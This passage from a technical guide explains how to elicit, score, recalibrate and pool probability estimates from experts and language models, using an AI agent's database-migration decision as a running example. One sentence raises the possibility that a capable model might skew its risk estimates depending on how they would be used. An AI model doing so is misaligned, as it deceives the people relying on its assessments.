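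Model panelists also give ranges that are too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but more reasoning effort didn't consistently help. People's ranges are usually too narrow as well, but not by as much.

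The models' ranges were too narrow, but Hobor and colleagues largely corrected this with statistics. They used 30% of the questions to estimate how much wider each model's ranges needed to be, then applied that correction to the rest. For most combinations of model and topic, the corrected ranges contained the true answer close to 95% of the time. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may need less correction. The method requires similar questions with known answers, which rarely exist for catastrophic risks.

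### What nobody has validated

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 22 experts to list what the field still can't do. Some of these authors also built the risk models above, so they are partly describing weaknesses in their own methods. The paper describes human specialists as the most valid source of estimates, but few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. It is an open question whether superforecasters can substitute for such people on technical questions. Language models give plausible estimates, but nobody has shown that they are accurate for the quantities that matter.

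Using AI to estimate the risks of AI can also be circular, because the estimator may share blind spots with the system it is assessing. A sufficiently capable model might even skew its answers depending on how they would be used. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more than a model that is at least as accurate.

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but neither human nor AI panels can check their estimates this way, because the AI catastrophes being modeled haven't happened. The usual substitute is to compare independent estimates, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

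Jackson and colleagues suggest more modest checks. Researchers can vary each estimate and see how much the result changes, which shows where an expert's error would matter most. They can also test single factors in controlled trials, for example by measuring how much better novices do at a task with an AI's help, and compare the result with the panel's prediction. Such a trial could show that the experts were wrong about one factor, but it would not test the model's final figure for total harm.

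## Should people with better records count for more?

When a panel's members still disagree after discussion, someone has to decide how much each answer counts. The simplest choice is to count them all equally. Performance weighting instead gives more influence to people who do better on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. The best-known version is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues in Delft developed in the 1980s. By 2018, more than a hundred expert panels had used it, on subjects from nuclear safety to volcanoes.

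### How the Classical Model scores an expert

Suppose a company is moving to a new kind of database and wants its engineers to estimate how long the migrations will take. For each question, an engineer gives three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If she is calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest.

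The organisers count how many true values actually fell into each bin. Let *N* be the number of calibration questions, *s*ₖ the observed share in bin *k*, and *p*ₖ the expected share. Then

mismatch = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ).

Statisticians call this sum relative entropy. It is zero if the observed and expected shares are identical, and it grows as they move apart. If a calibrated expert answered many independent questions, her mismatch would follow a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) defines the calibration score as the probability that a calibrated expert would show at least the observed mismatch. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means a calibrated expert would hardly ever do so badly.

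Someone who always gives enormous ranges can be calibrated but useless, so the model has a second score for information. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and extend it by 10% of its length at each end. Let *r*ₖ be the share of this interval that bin *k* covers. The information score is

Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ),

averaged over the questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads her probability evenly over the interval, and higher the more she concentrates it. On an interval from 0 to 100 minutes, an engineer who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Halving the width again would add only about another 0.6.

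An expert's weight is her calibration score times her information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers scale the weights to add up to 1 and use them to average the experts' probability distributions. They choose the cut-off that gives this average the highest product of the two scores on the calibration questions. In a common variant called item weights, the information score is calculated separately for each question, so an expert counts for less on questions where she gives a wide range.

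### An example with ten questions

Suppose two experts answer the same ten calibration questions, and B's answers are twice as informative as A's.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.0036 |
| Share of the total weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |

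A's mismatch is 20 × (0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that her calibration score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions, because a bin can't contain half a true value. B's 90% ranges contained the true value four times out of ten, which is typical of people in experiments. Narrower ranges raise the information score slowly but can reduce the calibration score a thousandfold, so experts don't gain by pretending to be more certain than they are. Any cut-off between the two calibration scores would remove B entirely.

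Real panels can be just as lopsided. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe nine experts who estimated the damage that invasive species do to the American Great Lakes. The experts also answered 13 calibration questions about fishing and other uses of the lakes in 2006, before the official figures came out. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to less than one in 100 million. Two experts received all the weight, 65% and 35%. The performance-weighted average scored 0.93 for calibration, and an equally weighted average scored 0.04. The two averages had similar medians, but the equally weighted one's 90% ranges were 34% wider.

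### Results on the questions that set the weights

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 panels from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Only 87 of the 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, though about four panels in five had at least one such expert. The paper compared each panel's performance-weighted and equally weighted averages by multiplying each average's calibration and information scores. The performance-weighted average scored higher in 32 of the 33 panels, typically by a factor of 3.4.

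This is an in-sample result, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Even if the experts differed only by luck, performance weighting would look good, because it would favour those who happened to do well on these questions.

### Results on held-out questions

A fair test of the weights needs questions that weren't used to set them. The questions each panel was meant to answer would be ideal, but nobody had observed their true values for any of the 33 panels. So Colson and Cooke held out a fifth of each panel's calibration questions, computed the weights from the rest, and repeated this for every possible split, of which there are 45 for a panel with ten questions.

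Performance weights still beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000. But the typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4, and it came entirely from the performance-weighted averages being about twice as informative. Their calibration scores were only about three quarters as high as those of the equal-weighted averages, so someone who cared only about calibration would have chosen equal weights.

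Performance weighting did much worse on some panels than the overall figures suggest. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weights scored 1.7 times as high as equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but less than half as high on held-out questions.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the analysis to 49 panels, including most of the earlier ones. Performance weights did better in 42 of them, but, as before, their average calibration score on held-out questions was lower than that of equal weights (0.43 compared with 0.54).

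Earlier tests gave mixed results. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a clear advantage across 28 studies but, a year later, none across 40. Cooke objects that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and heads and tails have come up equally often. Weights based on how well each expert predicted the tosses would be equal. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. Their weighted average then gives tails a probability of only 32%, and the test scores that average on the omitted tail. The example shows that the bias exists, but not how much it affected those studies. Most of the favourable evidence comes from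 Cooke and his collaborators, so a replication by other researchers would be valuable.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts in a panel really differ or are just lucky and unlucky. They shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times, giving each artificial expert a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If bad answers come mostly from the same few people, shuffling spreads them over everyone and lowers the panel's average calibration score. The real average was in the top 5% of the shuffled averages for 20 of the 49 panels, compared with the two or three panels expected by luck alone. Experts therefore do differ consistently within a questionnaire. Performance weighting depends on that, and also on the same people doing best on the questions that matter.

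### Better estimates, or better averaging?

Many users want a single best estimate rather than a distribution. Cooke and colleagues compared four ways to get one from a panel. The simplest is to average the experts' medians. Another is to average their whole distributions and take the median of the result, which can give a very different estimate. For example, if two engineers have medians of 1 hour and 9 hours, the average of the medians is 5 hours. But if each thinks her figure could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the median of their averaged distributions is 3 hours.

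| Method | Typical error, compared with the first method |
|---|---|
| Average the medians, equal weights | – |
| Average the distributions, equal weights | 22% smaller |
| Average the medians, performance weights | 30% smaller |
| Average the distributions, performance weights | 37% smaller |

Averaging people's distributions instead of their medians gives more than half of the best method's advantage, and it requires no calibration questions. Weighting people by their performance on such questions then reduces the remaining error by just under a fifth. Cooke and colleagues don't describe using held-out questions for this comparison, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

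### How much can ten questions show?

Critics of the model can reasonably doubt that ten answers are enough to learn much about anyone. Defenders usually reply that a little information is enough because experts differ so much. In most of the 49 panels, the best calibration score was at least 10,000 times the worst.

Ten questions are enough to catch serious overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated expert will score below 0.05 only about 3% of the time. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 40% of the time will score below 0.05 about 90% of the time, if her misses are equally likely to be too high or too low. An expert whose ranges contain the truth 70% of the time is still clearly overconfident, but she will score below 0.05 only about 30% of the time.

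The score is much worse at ranking good experts. If two perfectly calibrated and equally informative experts answer ten questions each, one will get at least twice the other's weight about 40% of the time. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical ranges and differ on only four medians. The expert whose four medians are exactly right scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. They conclude that people shouldn't read much into such differences, but the model sets weights in proportion to the scores.

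One option is to use the calibration score only as a pass mark and give equal weight to everyone who scores above 0.05. Cooke proves that a pass-or-fail score also rewards honesty in the long run, under the same assumptions as the full score. Asking more calibration questions also helps. The original recommendation was eight to ten, but Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 when the panel has a full day and no more than 35 other questions.

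### Choosing calibration questions

Good answers to calibration questions may not predict good answers to the real ones. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are a poor choice. Experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they answer questions in their own field. Hanea and Nane rank the alternatives by subject and by whether the true value already exists. For the new database, the choices might look like this:

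| | The answer is still to come | The answer exists, but the experts don't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Best: how long will next week's trial migration take? | Reasonable: how long did another company's migration to this database take? |
| Neighbouring subject | Reasonable: how long will next week's server upgrade take? | Last resort: how long did another company's server upgrade take? |

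The questions should also have the same format as the real ones. Hanea and Nane mention studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The questions should require reasoning under uncertainty rather than memory. One or two people who know the subject should help write them, but those people can't then serve on the panel.

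Held-out tests can't settle this objection because the held-out questions are also calibration questions, so the tests only show that performance carries over between similar questions. For risks such as an AI catastrophe, only related questions have known answers, so the case for weighting people's judgments by their past performance is weaker.

### When one expert gets all the weight

In 15 of the 33 panels, the standard method gave all the weight to a single expert. That makes the result sensitive to who that expert is and to which questions the organisers asked. For a 2018 panel on melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights 560 times, leaving out a different set of three questions each time. Eight experts got some weight in at least one of these splits, and seven of them got all the weight in some splits and none in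 others.

Defenders of the model reply that an expert with zero weight usually adds nothing to what better-scoring colleagues provide, and that organisers can check this by removing each expert in turn. On held-out questions, performance weights had a larger advantage when one expert received all the weight (a factor of 2.0) than when several shared it (1.4).

But someone with a poor record may be the only person who knows the decisive fact. In the earlier Delphi example, only one of the panel's five engineers realised that the migration would overwrite the support staff's edits. If her record had been poor, weighting the first-round estimates by record would have removed the panel's best evidence. The engineers should therefore share their reasons before anyone applies weights.

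### Gaming the score

Some weighting schemes reward exaggeration. For example, if each expert's weight is proportional to the probability she gave to the true answers, she can expect to gain influence by overstating her confidence. Cooke designed the Classical Model to avoid this. Because of the cut-off, an expert who answers many questions gets the best expected score only by stating the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles she actually believes.

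Cooke's proof assumes the expert believes that the true value has the same chance of landing in a given bin on every question. An expert who breaks this assumption can outscore an honest one. On ten questions, she could give one range that is certainly too high, one that is certainly too low, and eight very wide ranges, four with medians certainly above the truth and four with medians certainly below it. This guarantees a calibration score of 0.83, while an honest, perfectly calibrated expert averages about 0.44. The organisers should read the experts' answers, because answers like these would look absurd.

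An expert could also answer the calibration questions honestly and slant only the answer she cares about. An engineer who wants to launch this afternoon could earn a good score this way, which would give her slanted answer more influence. The organisers can make this harder by mixing the two kinds of question. Mixing works better if the calibration questions ask about future outcomes, because experts are then less likely to recognise them.

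### Are equal weights good enough?

Equal weights take no work to set, need no calibration questions, and are better calibrated on held-out questions than weights based on people's records. The main objection is that they produce distributions too wide to be of much use. Whether the extra width matters depends on the decision, and as Hanea and Nane acknowledge, nobody has shown that the two methods would lead to different decisions in practice.

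For the migration that has to finish within 60 minutes, the agent needs the probability that it will take longer, which depends on the upper tail of the distribution. A distribution that is too narrow could put a 10% risk below the 6% action threshold, while one that is too wide would at worst make the agent wait unnecessarily. Since the loss would be much worse than the delay, equal weights seem the safer default, perhaps after removing anyone who does badly on the calibration questions. If the company only wants to know roughly how long to reserve for the migration, performance weights are more attractive.

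### Seniority, peer ratings and self-ratings

Organisations often give more weight to senior people without measuring anyone's performance, and the evidence for doing so is poor. In a 2011 study of six expert panels, Burgman and colleagues found that experts' ratings of each other matched years of experience and publication records, but not how well people answered. In a 2008 study, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang found that weights based on scientific citations could produce very badly calibrated averages.

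Self-ratings didn't clearly predict accuracy in the forecasting tournaments either. Item weights are a more disciplined form of self-rating. An engineer who knows little about one kind of migration can give a wide range and lose influence only on that question. If she claims to know more than she does, her calibration score falls.

Seniority is a poor reason to give someone's probability estimate double weight, though senior engineers may still be worth asking because they may know more about the system or have the authority to approve a change.

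### Questions without known answers

Drazen Prelec of MIT developed methods that need no answer key. In 2004 he proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. People score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted and their own predictions are accurate.

In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same idea to choose an answer. Suppose a group must say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and the method chooses it even if most people say "yes". In their tests, the method made fewer errors than majority voting.

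Suppose five engineers say whether the migration's risk is above 6%. Four say no, and each predicts that 5% of the group will say yes. The fifth knows about the overwritten edits, says yes and predicts 20%. The actual share of yes answers is 20%, which is higher than the average prediction of 8%, so the method correctly chooses yes. But the numbers would be the same if the fifth engineer were wrong and knew that her view was unusual. The method is better suited to large groups, where several people may independently know the right answer. A team of five would learn more by asking the dissenter for her reasons.

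### Keeping records of an agent's users

An agent's regular users can answer far more questions than a panel. The agent could ask an engineer whether a test will fail, a backup will restore or a job will finish within the hour, and record the outcome the same day. No study described here has tested weights based on such records, and there is reason for caution because most of the 33 panels met in person. Colson and Cooke (2018) report that experts performed worse in a large World Health Organization study that questioned them remotely, possibly because of the format.

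Most of an agent's questions have yes-or-no answers. The Classical Model has a version for these, but Hanea and Nane note that it needs many more questions and that few people have used it. The Brier score is the obvious alternative. Cooke objects to adding up scores question by question, because someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total whether half the tosses or all of them come up heads. Murphy's decomposition solves this problem by separating calibration error from uncertainty in the outcomes. The average Brier score is 0.25 in both cases, but it is all uncertainty when half the tosses are heads and all calibration error when every toss is.

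The rarer the event, the more outcomes the agent needs to check someone's estimates. Suppose an engineer keeps saying 10% when the true frequency is 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the agent needs roughly 80 outcomes. If she says 1% and the true frequency is 2%, it needs roughly 900. Few engineers will run that many production migrations, so their weights would have to depend mostly on more common events, such as failed tests or late jobs. The agent would then be assuming that people who are good at predicting those events are also good at predicting data loss.

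While the record is short, the agent should treat the engineer as roughly average. A simple rule is

estimated score = (*n* × her average score + *k* × the team's average score) / (*n* + *k*),

where *n* is her number of outcomes and *k* sets how slowly the agent moves away from the team's average. With *k* = 50, her own record determines a sixth of the estimate after 10 outcomes and 80% after 200. If the engineers differ little in skill, *k* should be larger.

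### Outcomes that nobody sees

Scores based only on completed actions can't penalise false alarms. Suppose an engineer gives 90 migrations a 2% risk of losing records, and the agent runs them. She gives another ten a 30% risk, and the agent waits for the maintenance window. If two of the 90 lose records, her score looks excellent, but nobody finds out whether the other ten were dangerous. If their true risk was also 2%, the company spent $60,000 on delays to avoid an expected loss of $20,000.

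The agent can recover some of the missing outcomes by running each refused migration on a copy of the database. It can also ask about things that will become known regardless of its decision, such as whether last night's backup restores correctly.

A statistician might suggest running a random sample of the refused migrations. If the agent ran one in five, it could count each outcome five times to make up for the missing ones. Each observed outcome would cost an average of $1,000 more than waiting if the risk were 7%, and $24,000 more if it were 30%. Risking customers' records to score an engineer is hard to justify, but the method is reasonable for reversible actions.

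### Fairness to the people being scored

Fairness, one of Cooke's four principles for combining experts' judgments, means that nobody should judge the experts before seeing their results. But treating people equally at the start doesn't make their scores comparable if their work differs. An engineer whose migrations fail 1% of the time can get a Brier score of 0.0099 by always answering 1%, while a colleague whose migrations fail 20% of the time gets 0.16 by always answering 20%. Her score is about 16 times lower (lower is better), although neither has shown any skill in telling risky migrations from safe ones. The agent should compare people on the same questions, or compare each person's score with the score they would get by always answering the base rate for their work.

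If managers use the scores in promotion decisions, engineers may avoid difficult questions or copy the agent's estimate, which would make their answers less useful. Hanea and Nane recommend telling panel members how their answers will be evaluated, and some panels ask for formal consent. An agent's users should have at least that much protection, as well as the right to see their records and challenge mistakes. Old results should gradually count for less, since people learn and systems change.

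A low weight should apply only to an engineer's probabilities. If the person with the worst record on the team reports that last night's backup failed, the agent should still check the backup.

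## How should answers be corrected and combined with the AI's own estimate?

An agent with a record of someone's past answers can use a formula to correct that person's next answer before acting on it. If several people have answered, the agent also has to combine their probabilities, and then combine the result with its own estimate. Each step can move the migration's estimated risk across the 6% action threshold.

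### Recalibrating one person's answers

Recalibration adjusts stated probabilities with a formula fitted to past errors. The usual formula is the curve that described the novices' over-extremity in the blood-cell experiment. It turns a stated probability *p* into a corrected one, *f*(*p*), by way of log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

logit *f*(*p*) = *α* × logit(*p*) + *β*

To fit it, the agent takes answers whose outcomes it knows and chooses the *α* and *β* that make those outcomes most probable.

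The first parameter, *α*, corrects answers that are too extreme. One group of novices in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* started with an average *α* of 0.285. A stated 95% has log-odds of 2.94. If *β* = 0, multiplying by 0.285 reduces this to 0.84, which is a probability of about 70%. A stated 5% becomes about 30%.

The second parameter, *β*, corrects a tendency to answer too low or too high. It multiplies the odds of every answer by the same factor. A *β* of 0.69 doubles the odds and turns 5% into 9.5%, while −0.69 halves them and turns 5% into 2.6%. The novices needed only a small correction of this kind, with an average *β* of about 0.07 to 0.13.

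When the harm is rare, the correction should pull answers towards the base rate, and setting *β* = (1 − *α*) × logit(base rate) does this. With an *α* of 0.5 and a base rate of 1%, a stated 20% becomes 4.8%, a stated 0.1% becomes 0.3%, and a stated 1% doesn't change. If *β* is 0, an *α* below 1 pulls every answer towards 50%. That made sense for the novices, because half of their cells were blasts, but it doesn't for migrations if only 1% of them lose records. With the novices' *α* and a *β* of 0, an engineer's 1% would become 21%, and she would have to say "1 in 16,000" before the agent could proceed. An agent therefore shouldn't borrow parameters from a task with a different base rate.

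The formula can't correct an answer of 0% or 100%, because their log-odds are infinite. The agent needs a separate rule for these answers, such as treating 0% as 0.5%.

### A field experiment with rare cells

Epping, Caplin and colleagues tested recalibration in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 annotators judged white blood cells, and 20% of the cells that needed labels were blasts. A third of the images had known answers, which the annotators saw after responding, and only these images counted towards the prizes.

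About half the annotators in the experiment answered yes or no, and the others gave a probability with a slider. In each half, some annotators got feedback images that were 20% blasts, the same share as among the unlabelled cells, and others got images that were 50% blasts.

These are the approximate results with 20% blasts in the feedback. A probability above 50% counts as a "yes", and each group label combines nine randomly chosen answers.

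| Label | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, either format | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated probability | 60% | 3% |
| Nine people, share of yes answers | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, average of recalibrated probabilities | 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, same average, recalibrated again | 9% | 3% |

Recalibrating each person's answers caused many more blasts to be missed, but it probably reduced the total number of errors. For 1,000 cells, 200 of them blasts, the figures in the table imply 150 to 200 errors before the correction and about 144 after it. When only a fifth of the cells are blasts, someone who can barely tell blasts from other cells should seldom put the chance of a blast above 50%, so her calibrated answer will nearly always count as a "no". An agent that flags any cell with at least a 6% chance of being a blast would have flagged many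 of the cells counted as "no". The individual corrections were also noisy, because an annotator who did the minimum of 200 images had only about 67 known answers to fit a correction to, about 13 of them blasts.

Averaging nine recalibrated answers barely reduced the misses, because the averages were far too cautious. About three quarters of the cells with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. If nine people each see a slight sign of a blast, their combined evidence may be strong, but the average is no more extreme than their individual answers. Epping and colleagues refitted the formula to the averages for images with known answers, and misses fell to about 9%, or about 42 errors per 1,000 cells.

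The researchers applied this group correction only to answers they had already recalibrated individually, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the individual step was needed. Even without any correction, averaging people's probabilities missed far fewer blasts than combining their yes-or-no answers.

Balanced feedback also reduced misses but increased false alarms, and after that, recalibrating individuals made little difference. But a person's results on a balanced set don't show how she performs on the real mix of cells. Epping and colleagues suggest that platforms use separate images for feedback and for measuring performance.

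The labels' errors largely carried over to AI models. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on other cells with known categories. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, classifiers trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the blasts, slightly below the labels' own miss rate. Classifiers trained on the labels with the group correction had the lowest miss rate and were much better calibrated than the others. But every kind of classifier was worse calibrated than its labels, so a model still needs recalibrating even when its labels are good.

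### When more people make a shared error worse

Adding people helps less when they all make the same mistake, and it can make the combined answer worse. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts. Individuals missed 51.1% of the blasts, as the prevalence effect would predict. With majority voting, the miss rate rose as the group grew from one student to three, five and seven.

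Suppose each person has the same chance *p* of recognising a given blast, independently of the others. A majority of three recognises it with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below 50%. If each person misses a blast 60% of the time, a majority of seven misses it 71% of the time. Voting amplifies whatever most people tend to do, so it helps only if they tend to be right. If most engineers have stopped noticing a certain warning sign, asking five of them to vote is worse than asking one.

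Averaging numbers doesn't amplify errors in this way, but it can't remove a shared one. If each person's estimate has an error variance of *σ*² and any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

With a correlation of 0.5, asking five engineers instead of one cuts the variance by 40%, and asking a thousand cuts it by only 50%. A correction fitted to the group's past averages can remove a shared tendency to answer too low. This is why, in the field experiment, the miss rate fell steadily with group size after the group correction but stayed at about 55% without it.

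### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one by a fixed rule. For example, it can combine the estimates of three engineers who put the risk of the migration at 1%, 5% and 20%.

| Pooling rule | Pooled risk | Expected cost of running now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 8.7% | $8,700 | Wait |
| Median | 5% | $5,000 | Run |
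| Average of the log-odds | 4.9% | $4,900 | Run |

Averaging the probabilities, known as linear pooling, is right if one of the three engineers knows the true risk and the agent has no idea which one. There is then a one-in-three chance that the risk is 20%, and that possibility accounts for most of the expected loss. Cooke's Classical Model also averages probabilities, but with unequal weights.

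The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds of the answers, treating each answer as a summary of evidence. It gives probabilities near 0% or 100% much more influence than a plain average does. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%. Their logarithmic pool is about 3%, while their plain average is 25%.

That is an advantage if people give low probabilities only when they have good reason to. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. Suppose one expert gives the first bed a probability of 0.1%, another gives the second bed 0.1%, and each splits the rest evenly between the other two beds. Together they have nearly ruled out two beds, so the monster is almost certainly under the third. The logarithmic pool gives that bed 92%, but the linear pool gives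 it only 50%.

The logarithmic pool is sensitive to very low probabilities, which is a serious weakness if people give them carelessly. If the first engineer types 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear pool falls only from 8.7% to 8.3%, but the logarithmic pool falls from 4.9% to 1.1%. If she types 0%, the logarithmic pool is 0% whatever her colleagues say. Since people who answer 0% are often wrong, an agent should recalibrate answers before averaging their log-odds, or at least set a minimum probability.

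The logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether the agent updates each engineer's answer on new evidence before pooling or updates the pooled estimate afterward. Suppose the automatic check now warns about the migration. A warning is four times as likely before a loss as otherwise, so it multiplies the odds of a loss by 4. The logarithmic pool rises to 17% in either order. The linear pool gives 23.8% if the agent updates first and 27.5% if it pools first.

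Neither rule is right for every team. In this case the linear pool looks safer, because nobody has explained the 1% estimate and waiting by mistake would cost less than migrating by mistake. Waiting costs about $1,100 more than migrating if the true risk is 4.9%, while migrating costs about $2,700 more than waiting if it is 8.7%. Hearing the engineers' reasons could help more with the decision than either formula.

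The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which protects it from careless ones. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, compares the median with the average on 498 ForecastBench questions. Among members of the public, the median answer had a Brier score of 0.145 and the average 0.159. Among superforecasters, who presumably gave fewer careless answers, the scores were 0.111 and 0.112. With only three engineers, though, the median is one engineer's answer.

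### When to make the pooled answer more extreme

The averages in the field experiment were too cautious, which is a general problem with averaging. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal, because it doesn't combine the information each forecaster has. The remedy is extremizing, or moving the pooled answer further from its starting point.

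*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains why averaging experts' probabilities gives an overly cautious answer. Each expert's probability combines the base rate, which everyone knows, with private information. The average counts the base rate once for every expert, when it should be counted only once in total.

A common method multiplies the average log-odds by a fixed factor *d* greater than 1. The theorists Neyman and Roughgarden proposed √3, or about 1.73. *AIA Forecaster* used that factor to correct the average of ten runs of its system, which improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. The superforecasters' pooled answers scored best with almost the same factor, 1.72, although the researchers chose that value using the same questions they scored it on.

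Multiplying log-odds can push the answer in the wrong direction when a harm is rare, because it moves probabilities away from 50%. It would lower the engineers' logarithmic pool from 4.9% to 0.6%. But if only 1% of migrations lose records, 4.9% is above the base rate, and making it more extreme should raise it. Lichtendahl and colleagues therefore measure extremeness from the base rate. If it rains on 10% of days in Phoenix, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%.

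In log-odds, extremizing from the base rate looks like this:

logit(pooled risk) = logit(base rate) + *d* × (average logit − logit(base rate))

The right *d* depends on how much information the engineers share. With a base rate of 1%, their answers of 1%, 5% and 20% give:

| Engineers' information | *d* | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same facts, judged with some random error | 1 | 4.9% |
| Partly different facts | 1.73 | 14% |
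| Entirely separate facts | 3 | 57% |

The last figure follows from Bayes' rule if the engineers' evidence is independent, though it looks much too high. The engineer who says 1% has no evidence either way. The evidence of the one who says 5% multiplies the odds by about 5, and the evidence of the one who says 20% multiplies them by about 25. Together, their evidence raises the odds from 1:99 to better than even.

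Coworkers who read the same logs and attend the same meetings rarely have independent evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information reduces the need for extremizing, and can even make the best combined answer closer to the base rate than the average is. Their method was more accurate than existing ones in tests on loan defaults and defective used cars, but the forecasts came from algorithms, not people.

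An agent with enough outcomes for the group can estimate *d* instead of guessing it. The extremizing formula is the recalibration formula applied to the group's average log-odds, with *α* = *d* and *β* = (1 − *d*) × logit(base rate). The agent can therefore estimate how much to extremize by fitting *α* and *β* to past averages, which is essentially what the group correction did for the cells. A team of engineers will have far fewer outcomes than a labelling platform. Without a record of outcomes, an agent has little basis for extremizing, and its pooled answer will probably be too close to the base rate if the engineers know different things.

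### Treating a person's answer as evidence

The agent usually has an estimate of its own before anyone answers. It could simply average the two numbers, but an average always lies between them, even when two separate pieces of evidence point the same way. Bayes' rule instead asks how much more likely the person's answer would be if the harm were coming than if it weren't:

new odds = agent's odds × (probability of her answer if records will be lost / probability of her answer if they won't)

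Suppose the agent puts the risk at 5%, and the engineer has objected to 60% of the migrations that later lost records and 10% of the others. If she objects to this one, the agent multiplies the odds by 6, which raises the risk to 24%. If she doesn't, it multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, which lowers the risk to 2.3%.

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, applied this rule to image classification. They recalibrated a model's probabilities and combined them with a label from one person, using a table of how often people chose each label for each true category. These were the error rates with one model on each set of images:

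| Images | Person | Model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in 10 categories | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Distorted photographs in 16 categories | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

As few as ten images with known labels were enough to estimate the method's parameters effectively. But conditions were good for combining the person's and the model's judgments, because the two were about equally accurate and their errors were largely unrelated.

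If the engineer gives a calibrated probability instead of a yes or no, the same rule becomes

new odds = agent's odds × her odds / base-rate odds.

Dividing the engineer's odds by the base-rate odds avoids counting the base rate twice, since the agent's estimate already includes it. Suppose the base rate is 1%. The agent has seen a warning from the automatic check, which raises its estimate to 3.9%. The engineer hasn't seen the warning, but she knows that support staff will be editing records tonight, and she says 5%. Both numbers are below the 6% threshold, but the combined risk is 17%, so the agent should wait.

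The agent can also update the engineers' judgments with test results. Shaffer and Voicu (2026) do this for security controls in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*. They pool experts' estimates of how often a control blocks attacks into a probability distribution and update it with each test. Suppose a team's pooled judgment is that 90% of backups restore correctly, and the agent gives this judgment the weight of ten tests, nine of them successful. If 14 of 20 real tests then succeed, the new estimate is (9 + 14)/(10 + 20), or 77%.

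Shaffer and Voicu warn against relying on logs alone, because a control that catches 70% of attacks and doesn't detect the rest will appear from its logs to catch nearly all of them. Including the experts' estimate gives some weight to failures that the logs can't capture.

### Counting the same fact twice

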